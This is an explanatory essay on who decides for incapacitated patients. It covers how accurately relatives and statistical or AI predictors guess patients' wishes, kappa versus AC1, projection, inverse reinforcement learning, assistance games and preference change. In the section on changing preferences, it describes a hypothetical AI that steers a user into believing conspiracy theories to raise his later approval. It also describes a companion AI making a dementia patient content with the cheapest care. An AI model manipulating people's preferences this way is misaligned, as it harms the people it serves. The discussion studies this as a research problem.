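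If the widow's hospital had done this five years before her stroke, the model might have used the note about the nursing home to draft a statement that she would refuse a feeding tube if she needed permanent nursing care. She might have signed it, or she might have said that the locked doors were what upset her and that she would accept a tube if she could live at home. Either answer would have been more useful to her doctors than a 70% estimate made after she could no longer reply.

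There is still little evidence for these tools. Funer and Hempeler cite a review of web-based planning programmes that reported satisfied users, better knowledge and more documentation, but another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". They accept that many planning programmes have had low uptake and prompted little reflection. The number of completed documents is the wrong measure of success if hospitals ignore them.

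When an AI drafts a directive, a tired 80-year-old may accept a fluent draft because arguing with it is harder, and her doctors will then receive the model's guess with her signature on it. Funer and Hempeler warn that such systems could nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify trade-offs or invent information. It would be safer to ask for her own answer before showing her the draft, and to keep a record of her changes, because corrections would make her doctors fairly sure that she had read it.

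### How well relatives predict

Many patients have no usable directive, so doctors turn to their relatives. Researchers test relatives' accuracy by asking people who still have capacity what they would want in imaginary medical situations, then asking their likely surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

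Surrogates predicted patients' preferences no more accurately when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's treatment preferences. Both results are awkward because the law gives priority to a surrogate the patient chose, and families are usually advised to discuss these preferences. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that predictive accuracy cannot justify relying on surrogates, though they left open whether the practice benefits patients and families in other ways.

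More recent work has found nearly the same overall accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers and found that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64 and 75%. In two of the studies, surrogates predicted patients' wishes about stroke correctly only 36% of the time. Researchers use different questions and offer different numbers of possible answers, so these percentages are not strictly comparable.

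Some researchers found that discussion helps surrogates predict what patients want. According to Clayton and colleagues, Daniel Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In his 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had 1.89 times the odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. Matheis-Kraft and colleagues (1997) had some surrogates listen while the patient discussed values with a researcher, and they did better than those who had not listened. Volandes and colleagues (2009) showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia. All of them predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who heard only a verbal description, although the study had just 14 pairs.

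Sara Moorman's research with 2,750 pairs of patients and surrogates is evidence on the other side. In one analysis, patients' discussions made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong. In another, surrogates who had held informal planning conversations were no more accurate than those who had not.

What families discussed may explain much of this disagreement. A couple who once agreed that neither wanted to "end up a vegetable" can truthfully tell a researcher that they have discussed it, and still know nothing about each other's views on feeding tubes. Sulmasy's 1998 result concerned detailed talk, but he did not randomly assign families to talk, and families who discuss death in detail may understand each other better anyway. The video contained no information about individual patients, so it probably worked by giving surrogates a better idea of the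 disease.

Asking the widow's children what she said, about which treatment and in what condition, is therefore much more useful to her doctors than asking "Did you ever discuss this?" In a 2011 study that Clayton and colleagues include, adult children also predicted patients' wishes less accurately than husbands and wives did, and surrogates from families with little conflict did better than those from families with more.

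### Why 76.5% agreement can mean very little

A percentage such as 68% or 71% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would have been right. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a paper also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, give enough detail to work this out. They interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of them there for a stroke, and the relative or friend each patient had designated as a surrogate. Each pair considered four hypothetical strokes. In the first, the choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment. In the second, it was between tPA and a procedure to remove the clot. In the third and fourth, it was between tPA and joining a clinical trial, and the trial in the fourth would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better.

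Patients and surrogates agreed 76.5% of the time overall, and 96% of the time in the first scenario:

| | Patient wants tPA | Patient refuses tPA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate says yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate says no | 4 | 1 |

Nearly everybody wanted the drug, so two strangers would usually have agreed as well. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

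kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance and a negative value means worse than chance. For the first scenario, the arithmetic is:

1. Observed agreement is (191 + 1) ÷ 200 = 0.96.
2. Of the 200 patients, 195 said yes, or 97.5%. So did 195 of the surrogates. If the pairs were random, both people would say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.9506 of them, and both would say no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.951.
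3. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

In the table, five patients would have refused the drug, but only one of them had a surrogate who said so. A surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the real surrogates were.

The other scenarios follow the same pattern. The last column shows the number of patients who made the less popular choice and had a surrogate who matched it.

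| Choice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Less popular choice matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or clot removal | 87% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or standard trial | 74% | 0.11 | 0.63 | 9 of 43 |
| tPA or adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 41 of 84 |

Kappa has a weakness too, which is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. A few people can also change kappa a great deal in such cases. In the first scenario, it would have risen from 0.18 to 0.38 if one more of the five refusers had been matched with a surrogate who also said no, with the totals unchanged. Bryant and colleagues therefore prefer a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which puts chance agreement in that scenario at about 5% instead of 95%. On that measure, surrogates did well in the first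 two scenarios and fairly well in the third.

AC1 is a reasonable guide to how often surrogates and patients will agree, and they agree often on common treatments. Kappa is more useful to a doctor whose patient may have unusual preferences, because it reflects whether surrogates can tell one patient's preferences from another's. The choice of statistic makes no difference in the fourth scenario, where surrogates did no better than chance.

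Surrogates' confidence hardly reflected their accuracy. When asked how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice, they gave an average of 8.4 out of 10 in the first scenario and 7.5 in the fourth. Bryant and colleagues read the decline as a sign that surrogates have some sense of their own accuracy, but 7.5 is high for predictions about as accurate as a coin toss. The interviewers used the same wording with surrogates as with patients, however, so some surrogates may have given their own choice instead of predicting the patient's.

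Married couples show similar overconfidence. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% answered correctly, and 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted CPR. People who felt sure scored somewhat higher, so confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

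Husbands and wives in that survey were most accurate, at 81.3%, when predicting whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after losing capacity with little hope of regaining it. But 94.6% of respondents said they would forgo it themselves, so assuming that every partner would do so would have been more accurate than the spouses' predictions. The 68% in Shalowitz and colleagues' review should be compared with the same kind of baseline, as should the accuracy of any algorithm proposed to replace relatives.

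### Answering for oneself

Some of relatives' mistakes are systematic. In *projection*, a proxy attributes his or her own preferences to the person represented. The largest recent experiment on the subject, by Lauren Hersch Nicholas of the University of Colorado and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026.

Researchers gave nearly 6,000 American adults short descriptions of two unconscious 85-year-olds in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. Both patients had depended on other people before admission, but only one had dementia. The researchers randomly varied other details, including the patient's sex, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, the treatment, the doctor's recommendation and the contents of any directive. Respondents then said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. They favoured it for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and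 39.8% of those without, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

Directives changed people's answers but did not settle them. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives the share of cases in which respondents recommended treatment:

| Patient's directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
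|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Asks for treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Asks for comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Psychiatric News reports that respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend treatment for a patient with dementia, even when the patient had requested it in a directive. The raw difference in the table is 25.3 points. The 18.6 is probably an adjusted average over all the versions, since it is close to the overall gap of 18.3. In 59% of cases where a patient with dementia had requested treatment in writing, respondents thought the surrogate should not choose it. They were much more willing to follow a request for comfort care, perhaps because most would have recommended that anyway.

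*How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment conducted in June 2021 with 1,445 American adults. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. The experiment compared respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves with those who would want invasive treatment even if they could never live independently again.

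When the patient had dementia and no known preference, 11% of the first group recommended life-extending treatment, against 51% of the second. When a directive asked for life-extending treatment, the figures were 66% and 84%, and when it asked for comfort care, they were 5% and 16%. The gap between the groups was therefore 40 points without a known preference, but 18 and 11 points with these directives. Directives may be useful even if they don't work as commands, because they leave less room for people to project their own views onto the patient.

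In the 2021 experiment, 74% of respondents who mentioned no personal experience of dementia followed a dementia patient's request for life-extending treatment, compared with 47% of the small group who did mention it. Clayton and colleagues report a similar result from Sulmasy's 1998 study, where surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatments had less than half the odds of predicting correctly. Someone who has watched a grandparent decline knows more about the disease, but may also assume that everyone would react to it the same way.

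There are good reasons to doubt that these percentages predict what families do. Respondents were judging strangers described in a few lines of text. The 2026 descriptions left out the patient's chance of survival, the severity of the dementia and the quality of life before admission, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about them. The wording also matters. In 2021, 72.5% of answers followed a dementia patient's request for life-extending treatment, compared with 41% in 2026. Respondents were also saying what a surrogate *should* do, and some may have understood the patient's instructions but thought the patient's comfort mattered more.

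Projection can be reasonable. People resemble each other, relatives more than strangers, so someone who knows nothing else about a patient can sensibly start from what they would want themselves. It becomes a mistake when they keep that answer despite better evidence. Nobody in these experiments stood to gain from the answer, so self-interest didn't cause the errors, but a relative's own interests could add to them.

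The widow's doctors could check for projection by asking each child first what they would choose for themselves after such a stroke, and then what their mother would choose and how they know. If the son would choose the tube for both himself and his mother but can't recall anything she said about it, his answer mostly reflects his own preference. The daughter's account deserves far more weight if she would accept a tube herself but remembers her mother refusing one for her late husband.

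## How can an AI infer what someone would want?

A remark about a nursing home, a box ticked in a lawyer's office and a daughter's memory may all be evidence of the same wish, but surrogates usually have to weigh them intuitively. *Value learning* is a family of AI methods that weigh such evidence mathematically, inferring what someone wants from their choices, words and other information. Most of the theory assumes that the person is still making choices and can object to a bad guess, but an unconscious patient can do neither.

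### Choices as noisy evidence

Value learning treats a person's values as an unknown *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the person wants it. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a reward function. An AI can't observe the function directly, so it has to work from what the person does, and people don't always do what they most want. They get tired, misread forms and give in to their families. The standard model allows for this by making the probability of an action depend on its utility:

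probability of action *a* ∝ exp(β × utility of *a*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(*x*) is the number 2.718... raised to the power *x*. Beta (β) measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. In between, they often make mistakes when two options are almost equally good, but rarely when one is much better.

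Suppose accepting a few days on a ventilator is worth 1.4 units more to a patient than refusing. If his beta is 1, the chance that he accepts is exp(1.4) ÷ (exp(1.4) + 1), or about 80%. If he is exhausted and his beta falls to 0.2, the chance is 57%, so his answer is much weaker evidence of what he wants. Economists use nearly the same formula to infer people's preferences from their decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields reached it independently.

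To get from the choice back to the values, the AI uses Bayes' rule. For each utility function the person might have, it multiplies its earlier belief in that function by the probability that someone with those values would have made this choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When there are only two hypotheses, the rule is simpler:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

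### What counts as a choice

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

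A patient may have made five serious medical decisions in his life, far fewer than the 110 million trips, so a hospital has to use other kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to put many kinds into the same formula. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was bad. To use the method, an AI needs to know what the person could have done instead and what each option would have meant in practice.

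The same approach works for a patient's history:

| Evidence | What the patient could have done instead | How an AI might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| He accepted an operation | Refused it or asked for another treatment | His doctor offered no alternative |
| He told a friend he would hate to be on a ventilator | Said something milder, or nothing | He was being sympathetic to someone who was on one |
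| He ticked "no life support" on a form | Ticked another box or written his own instructions | The form had no box for a short trial |
| He left an old directive unchanged | Revised it or torn it up | He had forgotten it existed |

Most of the misreadings come from wrong assumptions about what options people had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that these errors can spoil the inference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, makes the same point about routes. Choices reveal what people value only relative to the options and information they had, so a model that leaves these out can mistake a constraint for a preference. If a patient went into a nursing home because nobody would pay for care at home, such a model would infer that the patient wanted to live there.

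Later researchers have extended the approach to more kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. Descriptions are probably the most useful to a hospital, because a patient who explains what he fears about a ventilator helps his doctors infer what he would want in many situations.

The last row of the table depends on an idea from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. A robot enters a room where Alice has lived for some time and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. A vase there is easy to break by accident, so Alice has probably been taking care not to break it. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm inferred from this that the robot should walk around the vase, although nobody had told it to. The longer Alice had lived there,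 the stronger the evidence was.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood where Alice never needed to walk. The intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the simulated robot broke it. Similarly, the fact that a patient never changed an old directive is evidence of his wishes only if he reconsidered it. If he reread it with his doctor every year and left it unchanged, an AI should treat each review as a new decision to keep it. If it lay forgotten in a drawer for twenty years, those years add no evidence that he still wanted what it says.

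### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A 68-year-old man is unconscious on a ventilator after severe pneumonia. His doctors expect him to need it for many months, perhaps permanently, and want to know whether he would refuse long-term ventilation.

1. **Starting point.** Of people like him, 60% would refuse. The odds are 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5.
2. **An old remark.** He once said of a neighbour on a home ventilator that he could never live like that. Suppose half of the people who would refuse say something of the kind at some point, compared with a fifth of those who would accept. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, and the odds rise to 3.75.
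3. **An earlier choice.** Four years ago he accepted a ventilator for a few days after an operation. Suppose 50% of people who would refuse long-term ventilation would accept this, compared with 80% of those who would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and the odds fall to 2.34.
4. **Result.** The probability that he would refuse is 2.34 ÷ 3.34, or about 0.70.

His earlier acceptance is only weak evidence that he would not refuse, because many people who would hate to live on a ventilator will put up with one for a few days to get home.

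A 70% chance of refusal sounds like a reason to withhold further ventilation, but that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that he would refuse. Count the harm of treating him against his wishes as 1, and suppose that withholding treatment he would have wanted is three times as bad. The expected harm of each option is its harm if it is the wrong one, multiplied by the chance that it is:

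- treating: *p* × 1
- withholding: (1 − *p*) × 3

Withholding is better when 3(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which means *p* has to be above 0.75. When *p* is 0.70, the expected harm is 0.70 for treating and 0.90 for withholding, so his doctors should continue treatment while they look for more evidence. In general, if wrongly withholding is *r* times as bad as wrongly treating, the threshold is *r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

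The doctors need odds of 3 to 1 and have 2.34 to 1, so one more piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would reach the threshold. A relative's account might easily be that strong, although its weight depends on what the relative stands to gain. If the doctors had started from 70% instead of 60%, the evidence they already have would have taken them to 78%, which is above the threshold. The starting figure would usually come from a patient preference predictor, and researchers are still measuring how accurate those are.

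Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know what he would want. Suppose the neighbour remark appears in his medical notes and his sister also remembers it. An AI that counted it twice would reach 85% and recommend withholding, though it had no new evidence. Medical records are full of copied sentences, so this mistake would be easy to make.

The factor of three is a moral judgement, and the patient may have had his own view of it. A man who feared being kept alive more than dying might have put it at 1, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. The factor can also change with time. A week of unwanted ventilation is a much smaller wrong than a year, so the case for continuing weakens if the doctors find nothing more. Once the factor drops to 2, the threshold is 0.67 and the same 70% is enough to withhold.

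### The same behaviour, different values

The arithmetic depends on the likelihood ratios, which depend on a model of how people act on their values. Choosing that model is difficult because beta and utility appear in the formula only as a product, so a decisive man with a mild preference and an erratic man with a strong one can behave identically.

Ng and Russell found that even perfectly rational behaviour fits a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a function that gives every outcome a value of zero fits anything a person might do, because it makes all actions equally good. They suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the least plausible functions, but it doesn't show that the person has the values the chosen function describes.

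More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer can narrow the reward down only to a family of equivalent rewards, "regardless of how rich the data is". For example, suppose we add a bonus to a person's reward when he enters hospital and subtract it when he leaves, adjusting for how much he discounts the future. This changes his immediate rewards but not which plan is best for him overall, so it does not affect his behaviour.

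More varied data can help. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that an observer can identify the reward by watching the same person choose in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. For the man on the ventilator, a record of how he weighed two bad weeks against a cure, and another of how he weighed two bad years against one, would be much more useful than ten more records of routine blood tests, which would add almost nothing.

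Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified a harder version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a set of values and a *planner*, which is everything that turns those values into action, including biases and mistakes. Different combinations of values and planner can predict the same behavior. Suppose a patient has signed every consent form a doctor ever gave him. He may value survival and reason well, or he may value comfort but be unable to say no to a doctor. In principle, he may even want the opposite of everything he agreed to and be reliably wrong about how to get it.

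Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this ambiguity remains even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve it. An explanation that reverses all of the person's values, then adds a planner that reverses them back, fits the same behavior and takes hardly any more information to describe than the person's real values and planner. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. To choose between explanations, an AI needs assumptions about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

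This result is less damaging than it first appears, because people share many of these assumptions and so often agree about what someone wants. Few doctors would think that a patient who screams during a procedure is enjoying it. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed much of the same common sense. Words help too, since a patient who says "I only signed because my wife was crying" indicates that his signature didn't reflect what he wanted. But words are also behaviour, so an AI still has to assume that he meant them.

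Problems arise when people don't share the assumptions used to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a patient always let his eldest son decide about treatment, one doctor may think he gave in to pressure, while another may think he believed families should decide that way. More records of him deferring to his son wouldn't show which doctor is right. An AI built on either assumption would still produce a precise answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point formally: if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

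*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It studies an observer who watches someone still finding out, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the person's average mistake shrinks towards zero over time, it can work out which option is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to recover how strongly they prefer it. If the person's choices settle into the beta formula, the observer can also recover the strength from the mistakes that remain, because people rarely make mistakes about things they care about a lot.

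A newly paralysed patient is a learner in this sense, so an AI should give his refusals in the first month less weight than his choices a year later. The result about preference strength also matters for the ventilator decision, because an AI that knew only which option he preferred could not tell the doctors how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

A hospital can reasonably predict a patient's choice without considering the values behind it when the records contain enough similar choices. Rawat and Rust illustrate the limits of this approach with Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists had almost no past variation to learn from, so they had to estimate what drivers wanted before they could predict the effect of a lower tax. Similarly, most patients have never faced long-term ventilation, so an AI can either extrapolate from their values,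 with all the difficulties above, or rely on what other people say they would choose.

### Assistance games

An AI can also deal with its uncertainty by letting the person correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, which is whatever the human values. The human knows what that is, but the robot has only a probability for each possibility. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, and the human has a reason to teach.

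In their example, a woman makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make one of each only when she valued them exactly equally. But if her θ is 0.49, making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, which is worse for her than 50 of each. She does better by giving up a little on her own turn and making one of each, so that the robot learns that she likes both.

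Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. The robot inferred the reward much more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach it than from demonstrations that just did the task well. People filling in a directive could apply the same lesson. Most will record their strongest wish, such as never living permanently on a ventilator. Their doctors would learn more if they also described a borderline case, such as whether they would accept three weeks on one for an even chance of going home.

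Newer versions keep the human as a player. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, and the human still knows the objective. A robot that no longer understands what the human is doing will typically choose not to act, which is sensible if the human is about to explain.

### When nobody can correct the AI

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a game with a learning phase, when both players act, and a *deployment phase*, when the robot acts alone and receives no more evidence about the reward. The unconscious man's situation resembles the deployment phase. They prove that the robot's best policy in this phase is to act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible. If the woman made two staples and the robot concluded that θ was somewhere between 0 and one third, it should act as if θ were one sixth and make 90 staples.

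The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. If they are wrong while the woman is in the room, the robot wastes one batch of staples, because she will see the mistake and object. If the AI has misread the ventilated man's remark about his neighbour, he can't tell anyone, and the error will affect every later decision about him. A further search may turn up an old letter or a forgotten directive, but he can't provide new evidence while he is unconscious.

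He also never had a proper learning phase. The woman knew a robot was watching when she made her paperclips, but he was talking about a neighbour and had no idea that anyone would treat his words as an instruction. Advance care planning is the closest thing medicine has to a learning phase.

Doing nothing is also risky when an AI is uncertain what a patient would want. If it stops giving advice, a patient already on a ventilator stays on it, and a patient who isn't yet on one may die without it. The hospital has to choose what happens by default, and the threshold calculation at least makes that choice explicit.

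The AI can still ask other people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a robot serves several humans who want different things and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The paper warns that people may then misrepresent what they want, and examines how far they are deterred by having to act against their own preferences to do so. This deterrent gives little protection at a bedside, because a son who misreports his father's wishes loses nothing by it. The set-up is also wrong for representing a patient, because an AI that added up the family's preferences would be working for the family. It should treat the relatives as witnesses to the patient's wishes.

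### Preferences that change

In all of these models, the person has one fixed utility function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her first request is a small advance directive, and her assistant has to decide whether to follow it, as did the doctors of Margo, the contented woman with dementia.

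The AI can also change a person's preferences itself. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would come to believe them and want more if his AI showed him some. Showing them scores -100 at the first step, when he still objects, and +100 at every later step, when he approves. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up his satisfaction at each step will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve:

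| Rule | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those they end up with | Gives the AI a free hand to shape them |
| Initial | Those they started with | Locks them in, however unhappy the person becomes |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the AI | Can't help them improve on that, and can still allow bad influence |
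| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter their course | May leave the AI able to do very little |
| Myopic | Those about the next step only | Ignores later harm and can still influence people |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have, which must all favour acting over inaction | May permit only inaction |

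Dworkin's position on Margo is close to the initial rule, and Dresser's to the real-time rule. The substituted-judgment standard is a privileged rule, since the preferences to follow are set by law.

Under unambiguous desirability, what the AI may recommend depends on what counts as inaction, although the rule looks like the most cautious one. In Margo's case, if the default is comfort care, the AI may not recommend the antibiotic tablets, because her earlier self would think them worse. If the nursing home routinely gives tablets, the AI may not recommend comfort care, because the lucid and adapted Margos would object. It may not recommend the hospital in either case. The rule leaves the default in place, so whoever sets the default makes the decision.

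An AI's influence on what a patient wants is hardly a concern while the patient is unconscious, but it matters much more for a woman with dementia who talks to an AI companion every day. The company that runs the companion could use it to make her content with whatever care is cheapest. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A record of what the woman liked before the companion arrived would be useful evidence. The paper adds that people have preferences at several levels, so an AI that acts on a snapshot of these preferences may misrepresent longer-term commitments.

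Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk bad influence or are too cautious, and suspect that no straightforward solution exists. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. That is true, but those friends can usually object to help they don't want, which people who cannot speak for themselves may be unable to do.

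### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the whole approach has the wrong goal, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. On this view, a preference is evidence of what matters to someone rather than the foundation of it. The paper also objects to the beta formula because people's mistakes are systematic and not just noise, and because a single number can't represent values that a person has never weighed against each other.

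The last objection applies to the man on the ventilator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one scale is good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade cost against quality, but they don't think it suits sharp moral dilemmas. He may have cared about being independent and about seeing his grandchildren grow up, and never considered which mattered more. The 70% estimate assumes that he would give a definite answer if he could be asked. If he has no settled preference, searching his records further won't reveal one, and his doctors need to know that the number may partly reflect his indecision.

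An AI could separately report that his records strongly suggest he valued independence, that they also suggest he would put up with a lot for his family, and that nothing in them shows which mattered more to him. His doctors and relatives would find this harder to act on than a percentage, but they would know that they were deciding which to put first.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Surrogates already work this way. The law sets out which wishes they should follow and what to do when they know of none, and it doesn't require them to maximise anyone's utility. The weak point is the negotiation, because unconscious patients can't take part in it, while hospitals, insurers and families can. People could settle the standards in advance,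 while they are well and don't know whether they will be the patient or someone deciding for the patient.

Role standards would not replace value learning either. A good representative for this man would keep others from exaggerating his earlier remark, press for a date to review the ventilation, and refuse to treat a convenient guess as his wishes. She would still have to judge whether he would want the ventilator, based on the same remark and the same earlier choice.

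## How accurately do AI systems predict a person's wishes?

The doctors of the man on the ventilator started with the share of similar people who would refuse long-term ventilation. Raising that share from 60% to 70% was enough to reverse what they should do, so they need to know how accurate it is. Researchers test patient preference predictors as they test relatives, by comparing their predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity. Most systems have scored between 70% and 87%, compared with 68% for relatives. This advantage is uncertain because guessing the same answer every time would have produced a good part of some of these scores, and the highest score comes from a test that was not blind.

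### Predictions based on what other people want

An early attempt used a rule drawn from opinion polls instead of machine learning. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) asked whether this rule could predict patients' wishes as accurately as the surrogates they had reviewed the year before. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would refuse it if the chance is lower.

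When applied to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. The surrogates had often known the patient for decades, but they did no better than a rule that uses no information about the individual patient.

The scenarios were easier than usual, though. Surrogates scored ten points higher on them than in the full review, and Shalowitz and colleagues think this is because many involved familiar things such as comas and CPR. They had to leave out health states for which they had no polling data, and families may need the most help with those. Many scenarios also gave no odds of recovery, so the rule predicted refusal if the description sounded bad and acceptance if it sounded good.

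Shalowitz and colleagues expected a predictor to improve once it took account of traits such as age, sex and religion. Georg Starke and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, a second added the kind of information found in health records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes better than their partners did.

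The hosts of Code & Cure recall in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, that the partners were right around 58% of the time and the demographic model a little over 60%. Another important comparison is with predicting "wants CPR" for everybody, which would be right as often as people want CPR. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) found in *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* that 58.6% of 1,430 people in the same survey wanted it. The share was 63.3% among the couples whom Meier and colleagues studied, and 65.2% when they weighted the answers to represent the Swiss population.

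| Who or what predicts the CPR preference | Correct |
|---|---|
| Partners | about 58% |
| "Wants CPR" for everybody | 59 to 65% |
| Demographic model | just over 60% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The best model, at 70.6% accuracy, therefore beats guessing the same answer every time by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The demographic model may be barely more accurate than such a guess.

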